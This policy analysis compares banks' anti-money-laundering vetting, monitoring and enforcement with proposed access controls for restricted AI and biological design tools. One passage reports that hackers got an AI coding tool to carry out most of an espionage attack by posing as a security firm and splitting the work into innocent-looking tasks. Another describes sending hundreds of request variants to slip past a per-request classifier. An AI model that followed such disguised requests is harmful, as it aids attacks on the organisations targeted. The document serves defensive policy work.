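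A researcher would apply through her institution, which would confirm her identity, role and purpose and vouch for her. The host (the company or laboratory that runs the tool) would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and would require more of them for more dangerous tools. It might require little for a small protein model, but offer a tool that designs whole genomes only to institutions with a proven record of oversight. Anyone on certain government lists, such as the US sanctions list, would be barred.

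Users without an institution would need a sponsor. A university could vouch for a visiting scholar or a small biotech company and would then be responsible for supervising them. Feldman and colleagues add that a third party might vet small firms for a fee.

The host would still screen the designs the tool produces and watch each user's activity over time, because the university can't see what its researchers type. When something looked wrong, the host and the university would ideally judge it together.

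The scheme has features of both banking arrangements but is, on the whole, closer to reliance. The host chooses and grades institutions, as a correspondent does with respondents, and can drop a whole institution at once. But it gives each researcher her own access and monitors her individually, which a correspondent doesn't do for the Nairobi bank's customers. The university already has a relationship with her and checks her using its own procedures, as the adviser does in the reliance example.

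Having universities vouch for users would not satisfy FATF's Recommendation 17. Universities answer to biosafety and research regulators, but nobody supervises how well they check people who want to use AI tools. A bank that relies on an adviser's checks also remains fully responsible for them, whereas Feldman and colleagues want the university and the host to share responsibility. They present the host's reduced exposure as a reason for hosts to join. A host that followed FATF's rule would have to accept that a university's bad vouching decision was its own failure too.

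### Who pays when the voucher is wrong

Feldman and colleagues rely mainly on one penalty, loss of access. A researcher who misuses the tool loses her access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users or ignores misconduct may lose access for everyone there. If hosts share a list of offenders, the institution may also lose access to other hosts' tools. The proposal does not provide compensation for anyone harmed.

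The penalty could therefore be far too small. Suppose that one researcher in 10,000 would misuse a tool and cause $1 billion of damage, that investigators would trace the misuse to the university half the time, and that losing access would cost the university $10 million. The expected cost to the university of vouching for one more researcher is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$500$$

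while the expected damage to everyone else is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$1 \text{ billion} = \$100{,}000$$

If her access is worth $20,000 to the university, the university gains by vouching for her, and the public loses. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the university's interest and the public's will be large whenever the possible damage far exceeds what the university could lose.

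A larger penalty would make universities more careful but also more timid. Hundreds of innocent colleagues could lose their tools because of one bad user, so an administrator might refuse anyone unusual, such as a student from abroad or a scholar between jobs. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is itself a sign of risk. That may be true, but the administrator may also have refused only because they had nothing to gain from agreeing. Banks reasoned in much the same way when they cut off whole groups of respondents.

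A host would lose revenue and goodwill by cutting off a famous university, so the university may not believe a threat to do so. Paid vetting firms are more worrying, because the people they vet are also the customers who pay them. Agents who sell shell companies have the same conflict of interest, and many of those in Findley and colleagues' experiment asked for no identification.

Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-funded state could set up a front institution, and they see the scheme mainly as a deterrent to individuals. The case of Danske's branch suggests another danger, that one department of a genuine institution could become corrupt. A host relying on a university's good reputation could easily miss a laboratory head who was taking money to sponsor outsiders.

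American rules for dangerous pathogens, which Feldman and colleagues cite as a precedent, partly address this problem. Laboratories that handle the listed agents must register, name a responsible official and control access day to day. The government also runs a security check on each person before the laboratory may let them in. Feldman and colleagues suggest something similar for the riskiest AI tools, with a federal agency reviewing individual researchers after their institutions have. They consider this the hardest version to carry out because it needs money and staff, but a careless or corrupt institution would no longer be the only check on who the researcher is.

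## What is watched after access is granted?

An honest company that passes the entry checks can later get a new owner, hire a dishonest employee or lose a password. Banks therefore keep comparing each customer's transactions with what they expected from that customer, a practice called ongoing due diligence. AI developers have begun to do the same with their approved users' requests, but no public body collects their findings.

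### From an alert to a report

Suppose a new furniture importer told its bank to expect about $200,000 a month from shops at home and payments of about $150,000 to factories abroad. In its ninth month, $480,000 arrives from an unknown foreign company, and $475,000 leaves for a third country the next day. The bank's software flags any foreign receipt of more than twice a customer's expected monthly income if most of the money leaves within two days, so it raises an alert. (The figures and the rule are invented.)

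Experts write such rules in advance. Jensen and Iosifidis call them easy to interpret but inefficient, and report that over 98% of alerts can be false. A bank officer therefore reviews the alert. If she finds that a foreign hotel ordered furniture and the importer passed the money on to the factory, she dismisses the alert and updates the expected pattern. If the payer has no visible business and the importer's invoice describes goods that nobody shipped, she has grounds for suspicion.

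FATF then requires the bank to report its suspicion promptly to the financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is FinCEN. The bank must report suspicious transactions of any amount, including failed attempts, and doesn't have to prove a crime or know which crime it was. Consumer Finance Monitor cites a survey of banks in which a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate. A bank has to review alerts and build a case before it can fill in the form.

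The bank also raises the importer's risk rating, which brings enhanced checks, and it may close the account.

### Why the customer doesn't know

The bank is not allowed to tell the importer about the report. A launderer who knew of it could move the rest of his money and destroy his records before the police could act. FATF also wants the law to protect banks and their staff from lawsuits over reports made in good faith, because cautious lawyers would otherwise advise them to report as little as possible.

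Secrecy is hard on innocent customers. The hotel supplier whose bank misread an invoice cannot correct the mistake because he does not know about it, and if the bank closes his account, it may not be able to tell him why.

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office, gives one reason banks hear so little about the customers they report. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN has nothing to pass on, and the officer who reported the importer may never find out whether she was right.

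### How many reports investigators use

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, the automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000.

Estimates of how much of this material investigators use range from almost none to almost all, because they measure different things. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* gives figures from a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) gives a GAO figure that covers only cash transaction reports.

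| What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports as a share of alerts, 19 banks, 2017 | 4% (640,000 from 16 million) | American Banker |
| Suspicious activity reports that law enforcement followed up, same banks | 4% | American Banker |
| Cash reports that agencies opened in FinCEN's search portal, 2014–2023 | About 5.4% | Reg Report |
| New tax-agency criminal cases whose main subject appeared in at least one report of any kind, 2025 | 88.6% | FinCEN |
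| New tax-agency criminal cases that began with a report of any kind, 2025 | 11.7% | FinCEN |
| Active FBI investigations linked to suspicious activity or cash reports, 2025 | From 15.1% (international terrorism) to 47.6% (organized drug crime) | FinCEN |

The first three rows show how many alerts or reports led to anything, while the last three show how many investigations involved a report. Both sets of figures can be right because there are millions of reports and only thousands of investigations. The banks' 4% probably understates how often reports are used, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

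FinCEN's figures also show that investigators use suspicious activity reports more often to look up people they already suspect than to find new suspects. About 71% of the tax agency's new criminal cases had a main subject connected with a report, but only about 10% began with one.

FinCEN reports that 91% of the users it surveyed found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but warns that a low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that investigators will always value more information, just as people who receive a subsidy call it beneficial.

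### Why bigger fines can make reports worse

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a launderer, but usually loses only some staff time if it reports an honest customer. In the model in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), banks know more about a transaction than the government does, and the government uses their reports to choose whom to investigate. If the fines are excessive, banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions they find less suspicious, and the reports become less informative.

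A simplified version shows how. Let $p$ be the chance that a transaction is criminal, $c$ the cost of a report, and $F$ the fine the bank expects to pay if it stays silent about a real crime. Reporting is cheaper than silence when

$$p > \frac{c}{F}$$

If a report costs $1,000 and the expected fine is $5,000, the bank reports anything it considers more than 20% likely to be criminal. If the expected fine rises to $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

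Suppose the bank sees 100 transactions that are each 50% likely to be criminal and 10,000 that are each 1% likely. With the small fine, it reports only the first group, and half of its 100 reports are right. With the large fine, it reports both groups. Its 10,100 reports cover 150 crimes instead of 50, but only 1.5% of the reports are right. If the police have time to investigate 100 reports and can't tell the good ones from the bad, they catch one or two criminals instead of 50.

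Takáts suggests smaller fines and a fee for each report. The fee would raise $c$ and make banks think before filing.

The model is persuasive about incentives, but the harm from extra reports depends on how investigators use the database. If they search it by name, 10,000 extra reports about other people do little harm. Extra reports do the most harm when investigators are looking through them for new suspects, and only a small share of the tax agency's cases begin that way.

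*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Fines may not have the same effect, because they mainly make banks afraid, while an inspector can teach a bank what to look for.

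### What AI developers compare

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the importer's expected turnover is the use that a customer described in its application. Feldman and colleagues' proposal for biological design tools shows how a developer could compare activity with that description. The system would flag generated sequences that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would let a researcher continue if she had said she was developing influenza vaccines, but would investigate further if she had said she was studying mitochondria. The host could freeze the flagged designs during the review, but it would not suspend anyone until a person had looked at the case.

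OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how closely they compare customers' requests with their applications to the cybersecurity programs. OpenAI requires customers to stay within the approved scope and to use the account and project named in the approval. Anthropic lets Red Team and Specialized customers add only people from the team named in their application. A developer can easily check these conditions, but the requests alone don't show whether a tester has permission to attack a particular network. A reviewer would have to ask for the contract, as the bank officer asked for the invoice.

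Developers, like banks, can also look at more than one event at a time. A single payment or a single request often proves nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. If each has a 1% chance, then 300 of them succeed at least once with probability

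$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A classifier that evaluates each request separately may block 299 of a user's attempts and allow one that seems harmless, even though anyone who reviews all 300 together can tell what the user is doing.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a hacking campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the attack, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

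Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September, investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the victims. It detected the hackers by how they used the accounts. A state's front company could have passed a check of names and documents.

The case doesn't show that monitoring can replace entry checks, because monitoring detected the hackers only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The hackers got far by merely claiming to be security testers, which Anthropic's Red Team application now requires a firm to prove. Outsiders had to take much of the story on trust because the report gave few technical details that defenders could use to check it.

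### How long developers keep the text

A developer can connect requests across weeks only if somebody has kept them. Many companies had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither their requests nor the answers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept both by default for at least 30 days for its most capable models. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the new rule overrode the zero-retention agreements for those models, and customers could not opt out.

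Many regulated businesses couldn't accept this. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outsider will see their papers. On 19 August OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies. Anthropic soon announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until the system was ready. This was an exception rather than a reversal, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called it, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default when the company added two models to the list in November.

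The table compares the three arrangements, based on Anthropic's terms, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| | Anthropic's default | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI in a form only the customer can decrypt |
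| Who can read flagged text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's own staff | The customer's own staff |
| What the developer's staff learn | The flagged conversation | Not stated | The type and severity of the alert |

The cybersecurity programs have their own retention rules. Anthropic requires retention from everyone in its program except customers with an exemption, who may use the program internally without it. OpenAI doesn't include zero retention with Daybreak approval, and a project with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. A cloud platform can add a longer retention period. Ansari found that Google's platform logs requests to certain Anthropic models for 60 days.

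Even 60 days is short compared with the five years that banks keep records. If an attacker spreads his work over four months, a 30-day window will never contain all of it, unless the developer kept something from early on because it looked suspicious.

Both of the newer systems also reverse the banks' rule of secrecy by sending the alert to the customer. This works well if a thief is using a hospital's account, since the hospital will want to know, but if the customer is a front company, the alert warns the suspect. OpenAI can still act on the type and severity of the alert, and Anthropic says its automatic enforcement also applies to customers with zero retention. But alerting the customer is safest when the developer has already established that the customer is honest, so it makes the entry checks more important.

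### Is the approved person still the user?

Vetting and monitoring do little good if someone else takes over the account. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name. Anthropic reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen business credentials.

Anthropic requires approved organizations in its lowest cybersecurity tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can then use it for three and a half days on average, whereas a key that never expires works until somebody notices the theft. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow API keys, which the two higher tiers already require customers to turn off. Anthropic recommends that customers' software instead get a temporary credential by proving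 its identity through a system the customer already runs.

People need a different safeguard, because a fake login page can trick them into typing a password and even a one-time code. A hardware key is a small device that stores a secret that never leaves it. The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake page gets nothing useful. OpenAI made hardware keys compulsory for its most advanced cybersecurity models from 1 September 2026, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance.

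Forrester points out that someone has to be present to use the key, which is awkward for software that runs at night. If the person uses it only once and the software then keeps running unattended, a thief can steal the open session instead. The devices also cost money to distribute and replace, and they are hard to get in some countries, so an honest tester there could pass every review and still be locked out.

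None of this stops an approved employee from doing the work for an outsider. Banks have the same problem with people who open accounts in their own names and let criminals use them. In both cases, only the pattern of use can reveal the misuse.

### Who receives an AI developer's suspicions?

If the furniture importer's bank closes its account, the importer can try another bank, but the report stays with FinCEN. A second bank's report about the same company goes into the same database. FinCEN can also ask banks whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In 2025 it passed on 1,065 such requests from investigators. The requests concerned 6,883 people and companies, and FinCEN received 64,259 positive responses. FinCEN also exchanges information with its foreign counterparts through the Egmont Group, which has 182 members.

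AI has no equivalent of a financial intelligence unit. Instead, developers publish threat reports. Dataconomy describes one in which OpenAI disclosed disrupting more than 40 networks. Developers use these reports to warn the public and other companies about new methods, but each developer decides what to include and when to publish. A financial intelligence unit, by contrast, receives cases whether or not they reflect well on the bank.

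Developers also share some information directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has shared technical signs of copying by rival laboratories. American banks have a clearer basis for sharing, because a section of the USA PATRIOT Act permits registered firms to share information about suspected laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 firms have registered, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, or 1.4%, mentioned such sharing. Permission alone may therefore not lead to much sharing among AI developers, who are also competitors and, as Egan and Heim noted of cloud providers, may worry about antitrust law.

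The law requires AI developers to report certain content and incidents. OpenAI has to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps flagged images for human review even for customers with zero retention. This reporting duty is the most like a bank's, because it covers what a user did, whether or not a disaster followed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of both kinds of incident among the sources for its risk assessments.

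These two laws cover harm or serious failures, not suspicious customers. If a developer refuses to help a front company with an attack and closes its account, it may not have to report the incident as long as nobody is hurt. The front company can then apply to another developer, which won't know what happened. Ansari argues that the financial system copes with evasion only because it has bodies such as FATF and the Egmont Group, and that without similar bodies, AI monitoring will face the same evasion and have no comparable response.

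A duty to report suspicious users could close this gap, but it would also create the over-reporting problem Takáts describes. Developers handle far more requests than banks handle suspicious payments, and a heavy fine for each missed attacker would encourage them to report every odd question about viruses.

### The privacy objection

Requests to an AI model can reveal much more than payments do. For example, a developer may learn what a man told his doctor, while his bank learns only that he paid the clinic. New users also seek access to records once they are collected. American agencies and their partners searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in 2025, and Cato argues that each search should have required a warrant.

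Anthropic's first reply is that, by default, none of its staff can read the retained text. A reviewer can open it only through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and opening it leaves an entry in a log the reviewer can't alter. These limits are sensible, but customers have to trust the company to keep them, and a court could still demand the text while it exists.

Keeping the text with the customer, or encrypted with the customer's key, is a better answer. It protects a law firm's papers even from a curious employee of the developer, but it also prevents employees from reading the text, which might have shown them that an alert was false. OpenAI can decide whether to restrict a customer knowing only the alert's type and severity, and the customer may have to hand over the text to clear itself. A host using this design could not carry out the human review that Feldman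 and colleagues want before any suspension, unless it left the review to the customer or its institution.

The better protection is also mainly for businesses. Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans before the new rule, and it offers the zero-retention exception only to eligible organizations. An independent security researcher who joins the lowest tier on a personal plan therefore gives up more privacy than a large bank does, even though the bank's account could do more damage if misused.

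## How do authorities judge a program after it has failed?

When money laundering at a bank comes to light, the authorities must decide whether the bank did something wrong or was merely unlucky. Under both American and British law, they judge the bank's controls more than the result, so a bank with reasonable controls can miss a launderer without breaking the law. The best-known cases hardly test this principle, because the bank had usually received a warning or ignored plain evidence long before it was fined. A careful AI developer should worry more about making a reasonable decision about a customer who then does great harm.

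### The legal tests

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, sets out the main American tests. A bank needs internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training, and risk-based procedures for customer due diligence. Its controls on accounts for foreign banks must be "reasonably designed" to detect and report money laundering, and bank regulators apply the same phrase to the whole program. To meet this standard, a bank must show that its system was sensible, but the system need not have caught every launderer.

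The test for individual reports is stricter. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something is wrong. The last four words mean that a bank can break the rule without suspecting anything, if the facts it held should have made it suspicious. An examiner who already knows the customer was a criminal may find it easy to conclude that the bank should have been suspicious.

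FinCEN described Bank of America's violations as willful. To establish willfulness in this kind of civil case, FinCEN only has to show reckless disregard or willful blindness. It doesn't have to show that the bank had a bad motive or knew its conduct was illegal.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) against the British bank Monzo applies a similar standard of reasonableness. A firm must take "reasonable steps" to organize its affairs responsibly, with adequate systems for managing risk. Under the money laundering regulations, its controls must also be appropriate and proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its business. A bank can therefore fall below the standard if it grows but its controls stay the same.

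### Six cases

The table shows five well-known cases and the most important decision of 2026.

| Bank | Rating or control at issue | What followed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC (2012) | Its American bank gave Mexico the lowest of four risk ratings | Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million | $1.92 billion |
| TD Bank (2024) | Automatic monitoring left out about 92% of transaction volume | Three networks moved more than $670 million | About $3.1 billion |
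| Starling (2024) | Incomplete sanctions screening; a ban on new high-risk customers | The bank opened over 54,000 accounts in breach of the ban | £29 million |
| Monzo (2025) | Little information about new customers; a similar ban | The bank opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the ban | £21.1 million |
| Barclays (2025) | Weak checks on two corporate clients | One client received £46.8 million from a suspected laundering operation | £42.4 million |
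| Bank of America (2026) | A scoring threshold that kept alerts from investigators | The bank reported over $5 billion in suspicious transactions late | $1.21 billion |

The penalties are a poor guide to how bad each bank's conduct was, because countries calculate them differently and the banks vary widely in size. American authorities also sometimes count a payment to one agency towards another agency's penalty. IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures* reports that Bank of America's $750 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, counts towards FinCEN's $1.2 billion.

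### Warnings that banks did not act on

HSBC's American bank rated Mexico as "standard" risk from 2006 to 2009, although government reports and newspapers described widespread laundering of drug money there. Because of that rating, the bank did not monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. American prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges for five years in return for payment and reform. They could fault the rating without relying on hindsight because the evidence against it was public when the bank made it.

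TD Bank's compliance program failed mostly because it was underfunded. Executives kept its budget roughly flat while the bank grew. Between 2018 and 2024, the bank's American business did not automatically monitor about $18.3 trillion of customer activity, even though staff had pointed out gaps. TD pleaded guilty in October 2024, and the OCC limited how large its American retail banks could become.

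Barclays received two fines. The larger one concerned its client Stunt & Co, a gold dealer that received £46.8 million in about a year from Fowler Oldfield, a company at the centre of a large money laundering case. Police told Barclays that they suspected Fowler Oldfield and later raided both firms, but Barclays did not properly reassess Stunt & Co until it learned that the FCA would prosecute another bank, NatWest, over Fowler Oldfield. The smaller fine concerned an account for client money that Barclays opened for an investment firm called WealthTek. Barclays could easily have avoided this fine by checking the FCA's public register, which would have shown that WealthTek was not allowed to hold client money.

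### Controls that the business outgrew

Monzo, a bank that runs its accounts through a phone app, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. An outside consultant had reviewed its policies in 2016, before it offered current accounts, and found them adequate for a bank of its size and complexity.

In December 2017 the FCA told Monzo that it saw little sign that the bank was trying to learn what customers wanted their accounts for. Monzo replied that it was taking appropriate action, but in August 2020 it still did not ask customers this. By default it gave every new personal customer the rating "No Identified Risk", and most kept it. The bank expected to catch criminals later by monitoring their payments, although the FCA had questioned in 2017 how it could do that without knowing what activity to expect.

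Monzo's treatment of addresses shows how a bank can misread its own data. About 20% of its existing customers had failed an address check, compared with 47% of those it then considered higher risk. Although higher-risk customers were more than twice as likely to fail, Monzo concluded in early 2019 that failing was not a reliable sign of criminality and stopped requiring new customers to pass the check. Some then gave their address as Buckingham Palace. Refusing everyone who failed would have turned away many honest people, but the bank could have asked those who failed a few more questions.

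Checking customers against the database of CIFAS, a British fraud-prevention service, would also have helped Monzo. In August 2018 the bank compared 69,685 customers with the database, and 8.72% of them matched. It knew it would benefit from joining CIFAS, but its board did not approve membership until March 2020.

Starling, another app-based bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In January 2023 it discovered that its software had been screening customers against only part of the sanctions list since 2017, which was an error rather than a judgement about risk.

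### Bank of America and the 20-point threshold

Bank of America's monitoring system, Event Processor, scored each alert and totaled the scores for each group of alerts about a customer. It opened an investigation only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that some high-risk factors earned just one point. A customer who triggered only those factors would have had to do so 20 times before anyone investigated.

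The bank originally set the 20-point threshold by "stakeholder judgment" and kept it until December 2023. Its own tests showed that the threshold was too high. When staff examined groups of alerts that had scored just under 20 points, between 38% and 45% of the groups led to suspicious activity reports, compared with 4% of ordinary alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because a group contains several alerts, but the bank was clearly discarding cases well worth investigating.

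The bank had a financial reason not to lower the threshold. It expected that doing so would double the number of investigations and require about 750 more staff. A recalibration in 2021 cut the risk weights overall, and the bank described its purpose as "case load reduction". In 2023 the global head of financial crimes told a manager to repeat a test that had found gaps, and the conclusion of the second version was that the system was "working as intended". After the bank lowered the threshold, it looked back and found that nearly 8,900 reports, covering almost $4 billion, were missing.

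Two online car-auction businesses show what the system let through. Between October 2020 and May 2025 they received more than 680,000 money orders, which formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million in total. The average group was therefore worth

$$\frac{\$660{,}000{,}000}{220{,}000} = \$3{,}000$$

That is about the amount at which American rules require identification from someone who buys money orders with cash. In 2022, after more than 100 money laundering cases, compliance staff wanted to close one of the businesses' accounts. The relationship team objected that this was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. FinCEN accepts that a bank need not close every risky account and can monitor it more closely or restrict what the customer may do, but the bank's response has to match the risk.

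*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that the bank's software also reused old decisions. Once an analyst had cleared an alert as false, the system automatically released later payments that matched it. One mistaken clearance could become a permanent rule, with no written explanation of the analyst's reasons.

A bank can legitimately consider staffing when it sets a cut-off, but Bank of America chose its number without evidence and then resisted the evidence against it. The bank said in a statement that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and was "far along" in fixing the problems, according to The Standard's *BofA fined US$1.2 billion by US government*.

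### Broken promises

Authorities punish a firm more severely when it breaks a rule it has agreed to follow. In August 2020 Monzo agreed with the FCA to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers. Over the next two years it opened 26,325 accounts for such customers, partly because of technical flaws and human error. For example, it did not apply the ban to applications already in progress. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the FCA added £10 million to the fine to deter such breaches. That is about a third of the £30.1 million Monzo would have paid without its discount for settling early.

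American authorities treat repeated failures in the same way. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) describes a penalty imposed largely because a UBS brokerage had failed to make changes after a settlement in 2018. Bank of America signed an order with the OCC in December 2024. More than a year later it was still not passing on alerts as it should, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026).

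Authorities can also fault a firm over a policy it adopted voluntarily. Monzo had chosen to serve only UK residents. The FCA accepted that dropping the address check did not breach the guidance then in force, but criticized the change because Monzo could no longer tell whether it was following its own policy. An AI developer that publishes strict access conditions and quietly waives them would be easier to criticize than one that publishes looser conditions and applies them.

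### Does a written reason protect the firm?

Monzo had written down why it collected so little information. Early in the period the FCA investigated, the bank reviewed its approach and decided it was collecting enough for the risks it faced. The review noted that some of its findings rested on small samples, and it recommended further work on others.

The FCA's notice suggests that such a document does protect a firm, but only temporarily. The FCA describes Monzo's reliance on monitoring as "initially considered appropriate" but inadequate as the bank grew. It doesn't say who considered it appropriate, so the phrase doesn't amount to official approval. The FCA puts more weight on three internal reports from 2018 and 2019, which told Monzo that its early conclusion no longer held. The last described the gap as a regulatory breach.

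Under their manual, American examiners should not criticize a bank for failing to report a transaction if the bank followed an established process in deciding not to report it, unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Similarly, under British law, someone who took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence to avoid breaking the money laundering regulations is not guilty of an offence under them.

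It is hard to judge how well these protections work because published cases are a biased sample. Supervisors publish a notice when they fine a firm, but the public usually never hears about it when an examiner reads the file and accepts the bank's reasoning. The six cases above therefore show what authorities punish, but not how often they forgive an honest mistake.

### Hindsight bias

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how this affects judgements of blame. They asked one group of participants whether a city should take a costly precaution against a flood. They gave a second group the same information, added that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent.

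In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was worth taking, while 57% of the second group thought the city had been negligent not to take it. If the groups were otherwise alike, 33 of every 57 findings of negligence came from knowing about the flood. Warning some participants about hindsight bias and asking them to guard against it made no significant difference.

The participants were students reading about a drawbridge, not examiners reviewing a bank's files, so the size of the effect may well differ in a real case. Later experiments have found hindsight bias in judges too. A warning to "avoid hindsight" in an examiner's handbook is therefore unlikely to be enough. It would help more to have a second examiner review a mix of good and bad customers' files without knowing which are which. If she also finds the bad customer's file alarming, the bank probably missed something.

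It isn't always a mistake to learn from the outcome, because a failure does tell an examiner something about the process behind it. Suppose an AI developer approves 500 customers for a restricted model. If its vetting is good, one approved customer in 1,000 is bad, and if its vetting is poor, one in 100 is. The chance of at least one bad customer is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

with good vetting, and

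$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$$

with poor vetting. Finding one bad customer is thus about two and a half times as likely if the vetting is poor. That is a reason to investigate, but a developer with good vetting would still have about a 39% chance of facing the same scandal. Five bad customers would be far stronger evidence. With good vetting this would happen less than once in 5,000 times, whereas with poor vetting it would happen more than half the time. (The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that customers are independent.)

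### The banks' complaint, and the American reform

Banks complain that a risk-based rule becomes a strict one after a failure. If a customer who got light checks turns out to be a money launderer, an examiner will ask why the checks were light, so a compliance officer is safer checking everybody closely.

Supervisors can point to the examiners' manual and to FATF's statement that the risk-based approach is not a "no failures" approach. The six cases support the supervisors. TD's failure to monitor most of its transactions was not bad luck, nor was Bank of America's decision to repeat a test because it disliked the result. But most supervision happens in private, through examinations that end in criticism rather than a fine. Banks could be right about those examinations even if every published penalty is fair.

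FinCEN partly accepted the complaint in April 2026, when it proposed new program rules to replace its withdrawn 2024 proposal. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), the new proposal acknowledges that no firm can detect every illicit transaction. FinCEN also wants to ensure that examiners and auditors "do not substitute their subjective judgment" for a firm's own reasonably designed program.

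The proposal separates two duties. A bank must first establish a program, which includes assessing its risks and designing controls to match. It must then maintain the program by implementing it "in all material respects". According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, if a bank has properly established its program, regulators could generally take serious action over how it maintains the program only for a "significant or systemic failure". Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN first.

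McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* gives examples of such failures, including processes that leave higher risks poorly covered and data problems that seriously weaken a bank's defences. Minor deficiencies would not automatically count as failures. The rule would probably have helped Bank of America little, because the bank's threshold affected its whole system for years. A bank that misjudged a single customer after following a sensible process would be much safer under it.

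Commentators disagree about how much would change. Subject to Inquiry (2026) predicts that the rule will largely confirm what banks with mature programs already do, but that examiners will still ask whether a bank's use of resources fits its risk assessment. K2 Integrity notes that important guidance appears in the preamble, not the rule itself, so its weight in an enforcement case is uncertain.

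The word "significant" could also reintroduce hindsight. An examiner might call a failure significant because the process was badly flawed or because the harm was enormous. McDermott's examples suggest that the word refers to flaws in the process. The difference would matter more in AI than in banking, because a single customer of a restricted model could do great harm even if the developer had checked him well.

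### The record an AI developer would need

Suppose an AI developer gives a small security-testing firm access to a model that writes exploits. Six months later, one of the firm's testers uses it to break into a hospital's network. Bank examiners judge a program against statutes, guidance and a manual, but AI developers have no comparable rules for vetting customers, so a court or regulator would probably ask whether the developer acted reasonably given the information it had at the time.

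The developer can answer that question only if it kept the right records. The table lists the most useful ones.

| Question for the developer | Record that would answer it | Bank that lacked a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the tier have these conditions? | A dated copy of the conditions, the evidence behind them and the model's test results at the time | Bank of America, for its 20-point threshold |
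| What did the reviewer know about the applicant? | The application, how the reviewer checked each item, and anything that counted against approval | Monzo, which did not ask customers about the purpose of their accounts |
| Who decided, and why? | The reviewer's name, a short reason, and any objection from sales or safety staff | Bank of America, for its car-auction client |
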